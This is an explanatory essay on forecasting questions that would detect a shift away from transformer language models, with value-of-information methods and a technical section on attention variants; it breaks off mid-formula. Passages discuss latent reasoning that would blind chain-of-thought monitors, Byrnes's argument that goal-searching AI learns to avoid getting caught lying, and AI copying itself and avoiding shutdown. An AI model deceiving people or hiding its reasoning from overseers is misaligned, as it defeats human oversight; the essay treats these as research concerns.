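# Forecasting questions that detect a shift away from language-model-based AI

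## What these questions ask and why alignment researchers want the answers

Forecasting questions about the design of AI systems ask people to estimate the probability that the leading systems will still work like today's language models some years from now. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want the answers because much of their work is on language models. An early example is *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, which Matthew Barnett opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 27 July 2020 and which asked about language modelling in December 2025. The transformer is the kind of neural network inside nearly every current language model, and "state of the art" means the best current model or models, by some measure. In October 2024 the question had 61 forecasters and the forecast stood at 85%. By 3 November 2025, four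 weeks before the question closed, it had 66 forecasters and the forecast had risen to 94%.

A doctoral student in 2020 might have been weighing a five-year project on how transformers store information. A forecast near 90% would have supported the project, while a forecast of 40% would have been a reason to spend part of the time on methods that work for any neural network. Because the final answer came due after the thesis, the student could have used only the probability along the way, and a sudden drop in it would have been especially useful. The forecasts from the last fourteen months show no such drop, and the field gave little cause for one. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach reports a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformer among the top ten models on any major benchmark.

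### How current language models work

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To do that well it has to relate the tokens to each other. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, a question on another forecasting site, defines a transformer as a network that does this mainly through self-attention, a mechanism that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a capable human can.)

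In self-attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the new representation of "it" can draw mostly on "trophy". The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so going from a thousand tokens to ten thousand raises it from about a million to about a hundred million.

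That cost is a lasting reason to look for alternatives. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, which asks about January 2027, mentions the cost in its background text and cites a rival design, Eagle 7B, that had beaten traditional transformers on some tests. In the transformer's favor, Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* attributes its success to its ability to link distant words and to massive parallelism, which lets hardware process many tokens at once during training.

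Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model mostly stops learning after these stages. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the founders of the AI company Core Automation, stresses that users get a model whose weights hardly change again.

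Many models also write out intermediate text before they answer, a chain of thought. One of the founders, Rohan Anil, explains why this helps. Information passes through a fixed stack of layers, from a few dozen to about a hundred, and then the model must produce output. Each extra token buys another pass through the stack, so a long chain of thought lets the model take more steps in a row than its layers alone allow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that reinforcement learning can develop this habit, which Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls "a really big deal". (LLM, for large language model, is the usual abbreviation.)

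### Forecasts, prices and resolution

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities rather than buying anything, and they earn points and a reputation for accuracy. The site combines their entries into a "community prediction", roughly a median that gives recent entries more weight. In January 2025 the community prediction for Barnett's question was 87%, with a range of 80% to 93.2% showing how far the forecasters disagreed.

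On Manifold, traders use play money to buy YES or NO shares in a question, and the price of a YES share serves as the probability. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* market mirrors a wager between two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In April 2026 the probability was 64%, with 129 traders.

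Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money, which gives them a stronger incentive to be right than traders on Manifold have. A YES share pays a dollar if the event happens, so a trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance and can buy at 64 cents expects to gain 16 cents a share before fees, and buying pushes the price up. But questions about AI architecture tend to take years to resolve, which makes them unattractive to serious traders because money in a five-year question earns little until the end.

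Metaculus's question about January 2027 stood at 98% in early November 2025, while Manifold's question about nearly the same event stood at 64% five months later. The wording does not obviously explain the gap, since Manifold's "Transformer-like" sounds looser than Metaculus's "transformer" and should make Manifold's probability higher.

Resolving a question means declaring its outcome. The resolver, who may be a person, a panel or the platform, applies the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for what counts as a yes, by when, and on what evidence. Metaculus then scores its forecasters, and a market pays its winners. Some questions can end without an answer. For example, the Manifold question on the first AGI resolves "N/A" if no AGI exists by 2049.

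### What alignment research takes from language models

Some alignment researchers have a person or a second model check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning to cheat on a test or deceive its user. This method works to the extent that the model has to write out difficult reasoning, and even now the written reasoning does not always match what drives the answer. Latent reasoning, in which a model works through several steps in internal numerical states, would leave the monitor with little or nothing to read.

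Engineers have reasons to want models that reason in their internal states instead of in text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the AI company Pathway, tells Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that reasoning "shouldn't just be linguistic" and that verbalising it is not optimal. If Pathway or anyone else makes this work at scale, safety researchers would have to decode the internal states directly, which is a much less developed practice than reading written reasoning.

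Other researchers count on what models learn from human text. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction. The risk they take seriously comes from agents that plan over the long term and that developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Work on shaping a model's character also relies on what the model learns from human text. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) is pessimistic about how far such work can go, but it grants that pretraining gives later training a bias towards behaviour that humans can understand.

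In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled humans or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. He argues that the second kind of system turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because the search exploits the difference between the two. An AI built without imitation would have no human-like character for researchers to refine. They would have to build its concern for people from scratch, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how.

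Another assumption is that a model doesn't change after release. Safety tests before release examine one fixed set of weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that models that keep updating their weights would have serious implications for alignment research that assumes frozen ones. A test would describe the model on its release date, and copies that had spent six months learning inside different companies could behave differently from each other.

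### The dispute over continuity

Researchers disagree sharply about whether any of this will happen soon. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) estimates that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them will grant that the algorithms might change, but then answer every other question as if they won't. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", and loosely guesses that a different kind of AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

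Byrnes argues mainly from the human brain. Its design must be simple enough to fit in a small genome, yet brains built on it invented farming, science and computers without anyone supplying the training data. He concludes that a far more powerful learning algorithm exists and that someone may find it. He concedes that hugely profitable ideas seldom go undiscovered for years, but gives wheeled suitcases as one that did. The argument is good evidence that another route exists, but it does not show that language models will fail, and Byrnes says he does not argue for that in the post. By February 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he had stopped using the word "plateau" because language models plainly kept improving, and he admitted that he would have guessed less progress. He still expected them to stay weaker than a human brain in some respects, above all on work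 far from anything in their training data.

Some companies are pursuing the same direction. Core Automation's other founder, Jerry Tworek, championed reinforcement learning at OpenAI and in 2024 thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He now wants an architecture with a built-in way to learn from use, though it could keep part of the transformer. In an interview reported in 许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, Tworek calls it a losing game for a new company to train transformers against OpenAI and Anthropic. He says nobody has replaced the transformer in a decade because testing new designs was so expensive, but AI coding agents are now lowering that cost. Pathway's published model is still tiny, with 150 million parameters, or weights.

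Headlines about some other ventures overstate their relevance to this question. 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026) describes a physics model from the company Accelerated Understanding that does not use the transformer and, the company says, takes in 5 trillion units of data at once. The model predicts how physical quantities change over space and time, and is not mainly for text. Butcher (2026), in *France’s Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture*, covers a start-up that analyses relationships in large datasets for defence and security. Both ventures could succeed while language models still lead at general reasoning, so such news should not change a forecast much.

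The case for continuity does not require language models to reach AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Scott Alexander supposes that AGI does need a new idea as big as the transformer and asks how long that idea would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its simplest form, the chance of lasting at least another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). The transformer was nine years old, which gives even odds of a successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three.

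The same rule can be applied to Barnett's question. In October 2024 the transformer was about 7.3 years old and the question had about 1.2 years to run, so the formula gives 86%. The forecasters gave 85%. They may have had excellent reasons, but anyone could have got almost the same number from the dates alone.

Alexander adds that AI companies will not risk a new design while scaling up the old one still brings gains. If the gains stop, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes at the old rate. The best forecast is therefore to extrapolate from language models. That may be right about capability but offer alignment researchers little reassurance, because capability could keep rising smoothly while companies switch to a design whose reasoning people can't read.

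Much of the disagreement is about whether a language model can keep learning after its training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of this ability a "huge huge problem", and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, in the publication Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said the problem might be less difficult than it seems, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

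Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook to read. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the book, and he defends this thought experiment in the comments under the March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and the model has only one pass through its layers to work all this out before it writes its next token. He thinks writing notes to itself would not help, because the notes would only add to the textbook. A human student can learn the subject because her brain changes over several weeks.

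His opponent in the thread replies that written notes carry conclusions from the last layers back to the first, and that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. He concedes that current models are bad at this, but doubts that AI needs it to automate AI research, where plenty of easy gains remain within familiar concepts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that a long context plus a good memory system can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes.

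Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. He pointed out, as indirect support, that mathematicians were not getting useful new concepts from language models.

Byrnes also allows that someone might get language models themselves to go far beyond human data, but he thinks this would require adding the same result-driven search, which would bring the same ruthlessness. A trader on Manifold's market gave up a bet against the transformer because he expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If both are right, the transformer will keep its lead and a question like Barnett's will resolve yes, but the models will still lose the human-like character that alignment researchers were relying on.

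## Choosing which change to ask about

"A shift away from language models" can mean at least five things: a new architecture, a new training method, a new medium for reasoning, a new source of capability, or a smaller role for the language model inside a larger system. Each would damage different alignment work. For example, the end of the transformer might matter little to a researcher who shapes models' characters. That researcher would very much want warning of models that no longer learn mainly from people, which a question about transformers can't provide.

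Definitions of current AI usually combine several of these features. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the current paradigm as pretraining large transformers on human-generated data, fine-tuning them in several stages, and then freezing their parameters. A company could drop any one of these and keep the rest. The paper classifies a change as an "evolution" of the paradigm if a very large research community is already pursuing it with frontier-scale models. It describes true paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to predict, which may be right for ideas nobody has had yet. The distinction matters little for safety, because a change that thousands of engineers are openly working on can break a safety method just as badly as a surprise can, and it is much easier to forecast.

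### Five kinds of change

If a different architecture replaced the transformer, researchers who study the transformer's parts would lose the most. Some of them trace how a particular attention head, one of the units that carry out self-attention, copies a name from earlier in a text. A network that uses a fixed-size memory instead of attention has no such heads, so those findings would not carry over. Tools that look for patterns in a network's internal numbers are more general, and researchers could refit them to almost any neural network. Researchers who test models' behaviour could carry on as before, and so could those who read chains of thought, provided the new model still wrote its reasoning down.

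The training method is the procedure for adjusting the weights. It covers what the developer rewards, in what order, and when the adjusting stops. If a company let its models keep learning from customers, a model's safety tests and any map of its internals would slowly go out of date. The tools for making the map would still work, since the network would have the same parts, but researchers would have to run them repeatedly. Limits on which files or bank accounts a model can access would hold up better, because they depend less on what the model has learned.

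A shift from written to latent reasoning would undermine the monitoring of written reasoning but not research on internal states. Researchers could still test what a model finally does, but they would have a harder time explaining failures. Today, when a model fails such a test, they can often read its reasoning to look for the cause.

A model can gain a capability from human text or from its own trial and error, and the training method alone does not show which. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in 1 attempt out of 200, and after reinforcement learning it succeeds in 9 out of 10. The model had already learned the skill from human text, and reinforcement learning made it reliable. If the pretrained model could not have solved the problem in a million attempts, the skill probably came from reinforcement learning.

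This matters most for work that relies on models resembling people, such as character training and Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation. Interpretability tools would still run on a model whose best skills came from trial and error, but they might find concepts that humans have no words for. Security measures designed for a model that may be hostile would remain almost as effective.

A language model could also stay unchanged but become a minor part of a larger system. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, a language model suggested extra points and lines to draw in olympiad geometry problems, and a separate program made the logical deductions. Large retrieval systems, which *From AGI to ASI* discusses, give a model a searchable outside memory and could also take over more of the work. If a separate planner made all the decisions and used the language model only to write emails,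 teaching the language model to refuse harmful requests would prevent some harmful emails but do little else. Research on the language model would still be correct about that component. Monitoring might even get easier if the components sent each other messages in plain English.

### How the changes come apart

Eagle 7B, the rival design in the background text of Metaculus's transformer question, updates a running memory as it reads each token instead of using self-attention. But its developers trained it to predict text, and people use it like any other language model of its size. Kimi K3, a much stronger Chinese model, combines different kinds of layers, which makes it hard to classify, but it is also clearly a language model. A researcher testing either model's behaviour would hardly notice the difference in architecture.

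DeepSeek's R1 shows the reverse: a change in training made the written reasoning harder to follow, while the model remained a transformer. DeepSeek built R1 on an existing model. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers, and the model began to mix languages in its chain of thought. DeepSeek then added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance. A forecaster watching for a new architecture would have missed the change in the reasoning.

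AlphaGeometry is harder to classify. Its language model is a transformer, like today's language models, but its capability comes from a different source because DeepMind trained it on computer-generated proofs instead of human ones. The language model also does only part of the system's problem-solving.

Pathway and Core Automation are each attempting several of the changes together, so if either succeeded, one product launch could answer several questions at once. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay by a Metaculus employee, gives the example of two people who divide up the world differently, so that one finds a pair of questions so correlated as to be redundant while the other considers both critical. Similarly, the five changes are nearly one question only for someone who expects a single successor to language models rather than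 piecemeal replacement. Separate questions seem safer, because a combined question could miss a change that arrived alone, while separate ones would only waste some effort if the changes arrived together.

### What expert surveys have asked

Surveys of experts have mostly asked the combined question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a 2025 study, and 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

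The headline is about language models, but the survey asked about current AI approaches in general. A respondent might have answered "unlikely" because she expected a new architecture, continual learning, or robots that learn from the physical world, and the 76% figure doesn't separate these reasons. The figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Academics may know less than company researchers about what the leading developers are trying. The figure is compatible with the Metaculus forecasters' confidence that the transformer would still lead in December 2025, since someone can believe that AGI needs a new idea and that the idea won't arrive by then.

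A narrower item in the same survey is more useful because it concerns the language model's share of a larger system. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents thought human-like thinking would need at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. As it stands, this would make a poor forecasting question because nobody has said how to count methods. AlphaGeometry has one learned component and one symbolic component, so counting components would make it half symbolic, even if one does much more of the work than the other.

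The closest recent attempt to ask about new paradigms is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The published highlights are about timing. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so expected this in 2050. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on short-term forecasts, said 2047. These dates don't show which kind of AI the forecasters expect to lead to AGI. Two people might both say 2050, one because she expects language models to improve slowly and the other because she expects them to fail and something else to succeed.

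The institute could ask about the route directly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes its next survey, in which panelists estimated risks assuming particular scenarios of AI progress. The institute could also ask panelists to assume that leading models stop reasoning in text.

Questions about achievements have the same problem as questions about designs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it 81% and another quarter gave it 30%. Experts who gave low forecasts often doubted that the current kind of AI could do it. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven,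 the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, after about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

That result should have raised everyone's opinion of AI's abilities, but it has two possible explanations. Either language-model-based systems can do more than the doubters thought, or developers have switched to a different kind of system. A question about an achievement therefore needs a companion question about how the AI became capable of it.

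### Value of information

Dozens of nearer-term questions may bear on the change a researcher has picked, and most are not worth asking. Value of information is a way to compare them. In its simplest form, it is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her belief about that change.

Suppose a researcher who monitors chains of thought gives a 30% chance that the leading models will rely mostly on latent reasoning by the end of 2031. She considers asking whether at least one leading developer will release such a model by the end of 2027, and she gives that a 20% chance. A Yes would raise her 2031 estimate to 70%, and a No would lower it to 20%. The expected movement is 16 percentage points (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10).

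She also considers asking whether every leading developer will announce by then that it has abandoned written reasoning. A Yes would raise her belief to 90%, but she gives it only a 2% chance, and a No would barely change her mind. On average, the answer would move her belief by about 2.4 points. The question about one developer is more than six times as valuable, even though an announcement by every developer would be far more dramatic.

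Her later beliefs, weighted by the chances of a Yes and a No, have to average out to her present belief (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30), because otherwise she would already have a reason to change it. The Yes and the No therefore contribute equally to the expected movement, so she can calculate it by multiplying the chance of a Yes by the size of the jump it would cause and doubling the result.

Counting percentage points has a weakness, which is that it treats a move from 50% to 60% as equal to a move from 1% to 11%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, use a measure that gives the move from 1% about eight times the weight. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an old belief *p* and a new belief *q* it is

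D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is then the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(Yes) × D(belief after Yes, present belief) + P(No) × D(belief after No, present belief).

A forecaster who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so all of her questions would get tiny scores. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divide each score by the value of the best possible question, one that reveals the final outcome. That value is the entropy of her current belief, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). The "percentage of maximum" is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. The percentages for the two questions about latent reasoning are as follows.

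| Question | Chance of Yes | Belief after Yes | Belief after No | Expected movement | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer releases such a model | 20% | 70% | 20% | 16 points | 14.5% |
| Every developer abandons written reasoning | 2% | 90% | 28.8% | 2.4 points | 2.7% |

Even a very good question, one whose answer could more than double the researcher's belief, would leave over 85% of her uncertainty in place on average.

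Before ranking questions by expected movement, the researcher should discard any whose answer could not change what she does. Suppose she would switch to studying internal states only if her belief passed 50%. A question with an even chance of moving her belief from 30% to either 40% or 20% has an expected movement of 10 points, four times that of the question about every developer. But neither answer would make her switch, whereas the unlikely announcement could.

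She should also discard questions that partly restate the one she cares about. *The promise of conditional forecasting* excludes any indicator whose resolution criteria overlap with the ultimate question's. For example, "Will the leading models use latent reasoning in 2031, and will a newspaper report it?" would get an excellent score but be useless as a warning.

Researchers planning together may also interpret the same answer differently. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes an "evidence ratio" to account for this. The ratio is the gap between the group's average forecast after a Yes and after a No, divided by the typical spread of forecasts within each case. If the average would be 70% after a Yes and 20% after a No, the gap is 50 points. With a spread of 10 points, the ratio is 5, and the group would largely agree on what the answer meant.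 With a spread of 40 points, the ratio is only 1.25, and the group would disagree about what it meant.

They also recommend using several indicators that each correlate strongly with the outcome but weakly with each other. For a shift in architecture, the answers to two questions about different benchmarks would probably be closely correlated. Asking one question about benchmarks and another about which architecture companies choose for their next large training run would provide more information.

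### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether careful interviews produce more valuable questions than forecasting sites do. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interview began with the person's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were each at least 10% likely and would change this estimate a lot, and suggested 2030, 2050 and 2070 as dates for them. Supplying one of the best questions earned a $1,000 prize.

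A writing team turned the ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating the chance that it would resolve Yes and the chance of extinction if it did. The researchers used these estimates, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. They then asked the same superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question on that list. For comparison, the researchers picked ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, mostly because they had many participants.

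Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison scored above all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40 tries). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. Popularity was a poor guide to how informative a question was. A Manifold question about AI-made films had 1,023 traders, more than any other in the pool, and its score rounded to 0.00%.

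The interviews clearly helped, but the questions they produced were still not very informative. The average interview question for 2030 removed about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, so "nine times as informative" is relative to a very low baseline. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because people on forecasting sites choose topics that interest them, and nobody had selected those questions for what they reveal about extinction.

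The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, voting, travel or the internet. It averaged 3.55%, but one superforecaster's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the interview questions for 2030 would still have been roughly six times as informative as the popular ones, so the main result probably holds, but the ranking of individual questions does not. None of the differences between individual questions came close to significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

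This person thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but if it did, their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of the extinction risk this person saw came from cases where the event happens.

An unlikely event can therefore be very informative about an outcome that is itself very unlikely. Such events don't help much with shifts in AI design, where beliefs tend to start in the tens of percent. An event with a 0.5% chance can account for at most a sixtieth of a 30% belief, so questions about design should mostly concern events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely.

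The scores were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' one-minute scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with their 20-minute scores two months later. In the quick round, they all gave a score of zero to a question about revenue from deep learning, but it ranked second in the slow round. Scores for the later dates were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.99, though one extreme answer to a single question strongly affected those rankings. A research group using this method should have people score each question at least twice before trusting the ranking.

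Eleven experts who were worried about AI also took the survey, with four to six answering each question. They found the questions for 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum against 0.63%. But the later questions are less useful as warnings because their answers would come decades later.

The study measured every question against extinction, so it provides little direct evidence about shifts in AI design. Two of the 75 questions concerned such shifts, but neither reached the main survey. Well before R1 made reinforcement learning famous, one expert suggested that reinforcement learning over long tasks would become the way developers train leading systems. The writers turned this into a fairly clear question about training method, which would resolve Yes if the best public language model on a named benchmark had learned from tasks at least 100 steps long.

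Another expert proposed asking whether deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, would hit a wall. The question would resolve Yes if forecasting sites and surveys of experts agreed that deep learning was no longer promising, or if private investment in AI fell below its 2018 level. Neither condition is a very good test for a change of design. A financial crisis could cut investment while the technology stayed the same, and a different neural network that replaced transformers would still be deep learning. Relying on forecasting sites is also close to circular, because forecasters would be predicting what forecasters will think.

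Even the direction of an update can depend on the wording. The experts thought extinction more likely if AI locked people out of essential services. In a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that another project had asked a similar group about AI disasters that killed many people or did great damage. That group thought extinction less likely after such a disaster, mostly because society would recognize the danger. Questions about design can have the same problem. If a leading developer publicly promised to keep its models' reasoning readable, one researcher might be reassured, while another might conclude that the developer was close to having something unreadable that worked better. Before a question opens, researchers should write down which way each answer would move them.

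The interviews, writing and scoring took a great deal of labour, and a small group could not easily repeat them. Language models may be able to produce candidate questions with less work. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a session at a 2023 conference where participants judged indicator questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from people. The test was tiny and the model is now very old, but generating questions is probably no longer the most laborious part.

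Forecasting sites can also collect the scores. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions from the study, includes four pairs on the chance of extinction if an indicator happens and if it doesn't. The formula needs only those two probabilities and the probability of the indicator itself. A pair on whether the leading models will use latent reasoning, given that one developer does or does not release a model that uses it by 2027, would work the same way.

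### Questions that settle disagreements

Two people can each learn from a question's answer and still disagree as much as before. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* looked for near-term questions that would bring opponents closer to agreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, argued and proposed questions for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

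One of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap when it resolved in 2030, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Among the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Questions on popular topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, did poorly. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds, which is reasonable, but research based on such questions would be rather circular.

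A single question can sometimes settle a large disagreement, although the institute suggests that probably none would bring people much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less. Suppose two researchers give a shift in AI design a 60% and a 20% chance. If both would move to 70% on a Yes and 10% on a No, they disagree only about how likely the Yes is, and the answer will end their dispute. But if both give the Yes a 30% chance, and it would move one from 60% to 67% and the other from 20% to 25%, they will be about as far apart afterwards. The participants in the project were mostly in the second position, with fairly similar expectations for 2030 and very different ones for the decades after it.

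Byrnes and his critics both accept that language models keep improving, so next year's benchmark scores are unlikely to bring them closer to agreement. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment is a better starting point, but running it on a current model wouldn't settle the disagreement, because neither side expects it to do well. The question should be whether a model would pass after reinforcement learning had taught it to write good notes for itself.

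## Defining "transformer" so that the question can be settled

A question about whether transformers will keep their lead needs a definition of "transformer", and the original definition excludes models that people now call transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the design, described a network built only on attention, with no recurrence and no convolutions. (A recurrent network reads tokens in order and updates a memory as it goes. A convolution mixes each token with its near neighbours.) Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses both recurrence and convolutions, yet *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which analyses some of the model's internals, calls all 93 of the model's layers "Transformer layers".

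The label matters because K3 performs nearly as well as the leading models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in the company's tests. If a model like this took the lead, two forecasters could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether the transformer had been displaced.

### How information passes between tokens

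A typical layer of a language model mixes information between tokens and then processes each token on its own. Most disputes about what counts as a transformer concern the mixing step.

A self-attention layer stores a key *k*ₛ and a value *v*ₛ for every token it has read. For a token *t* with the query *q*ₜ, the weighted average of the values is

*y*ₜ = Σₛ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ₛ/√*d*) *v*ₛ / Σₛ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ₛ/√*d*).

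Here *d* is the length of a key, and the sums run over all tokens up to *t*. The exponential exaggerates differences between the scores, so the layer can give nearly all the weight to one token out of thousands. But the number of stored keys and values and the work for each new token both grow with the length of the text.

Linear attention removes the exponential. Leaving aside the averaging, and a function that first reshapes the queries and keys, the output is

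*y*ₜ = Σₛ (*q*ₜ·*k*ₛ) *v*ₛ.

This is only multiplication and addition, so the layer can do the steps in a different order. It can first combine all the keys and values into one grid of numbers, *S*, and then apply the query to the grid:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ and *y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ.

Suppose one token has the key (1, 0) and the value 3, and the next has the key (0, 1) and the value 5. A query of (2, 1) scores 2 against the first key and 1 against the second, so a layer that compares the query with each key outputs 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. A layer with a running memory stores 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 5), and the dot product of the query with that memory is also 11. The second layer never revisits individual tokens, and its memory stays the same size however long the text becomes.

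Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) used this rearrangement in *Transformers are RNNs* (recurrent neural networks) to make the amount of computation grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Ordinary self-attention can't be rearranged this way, because no memory of fixed size can reproduce the exponential exactly.

The drawback of a fixed memory is that its contents get mixed up. *Kimi K3*, a guide from SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, gives the example of a text that says Zhang San lives in Beijing and later says he has moved to Shanghai. Plain linear attention adds the new fact to the old one, so a later query is likely to retrieve a blend of the two cities.

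A variant called DeltaNet reduces this problem by reading what the memory already holds for the new key and writing only the difference. If the same key arrives with the value 1 and later with the value 4, plain linear attention stores 5. DeltaNet can store 4, or a value between 1 and 4 such as 2.5, depending on how strongly the network overwrites the old value.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the main mixing method in K3, adds forgetting. Before each correction it shrinks the old memory, and it does so at a separate rate for each of the 128 dimensions of a key. In the notation that Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, use to compare these designs, but with *S* for the memory, the update is

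*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁*D*ₜ + βₜ(*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*D*ₜ*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ.

*D*ₜ contains the forgetting rates, and βₜ sets the strength of the overwriting. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and the value predicted from the shrunken memory. Gated DeltaNet, an older, related method, uses a single forgetting rate for each attention head. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA raised mathematics results by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, so finer control over forgetting seems to help.

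State-space layers such as Mamba-2 come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. In simplified form, a Mamba-2 layer computes

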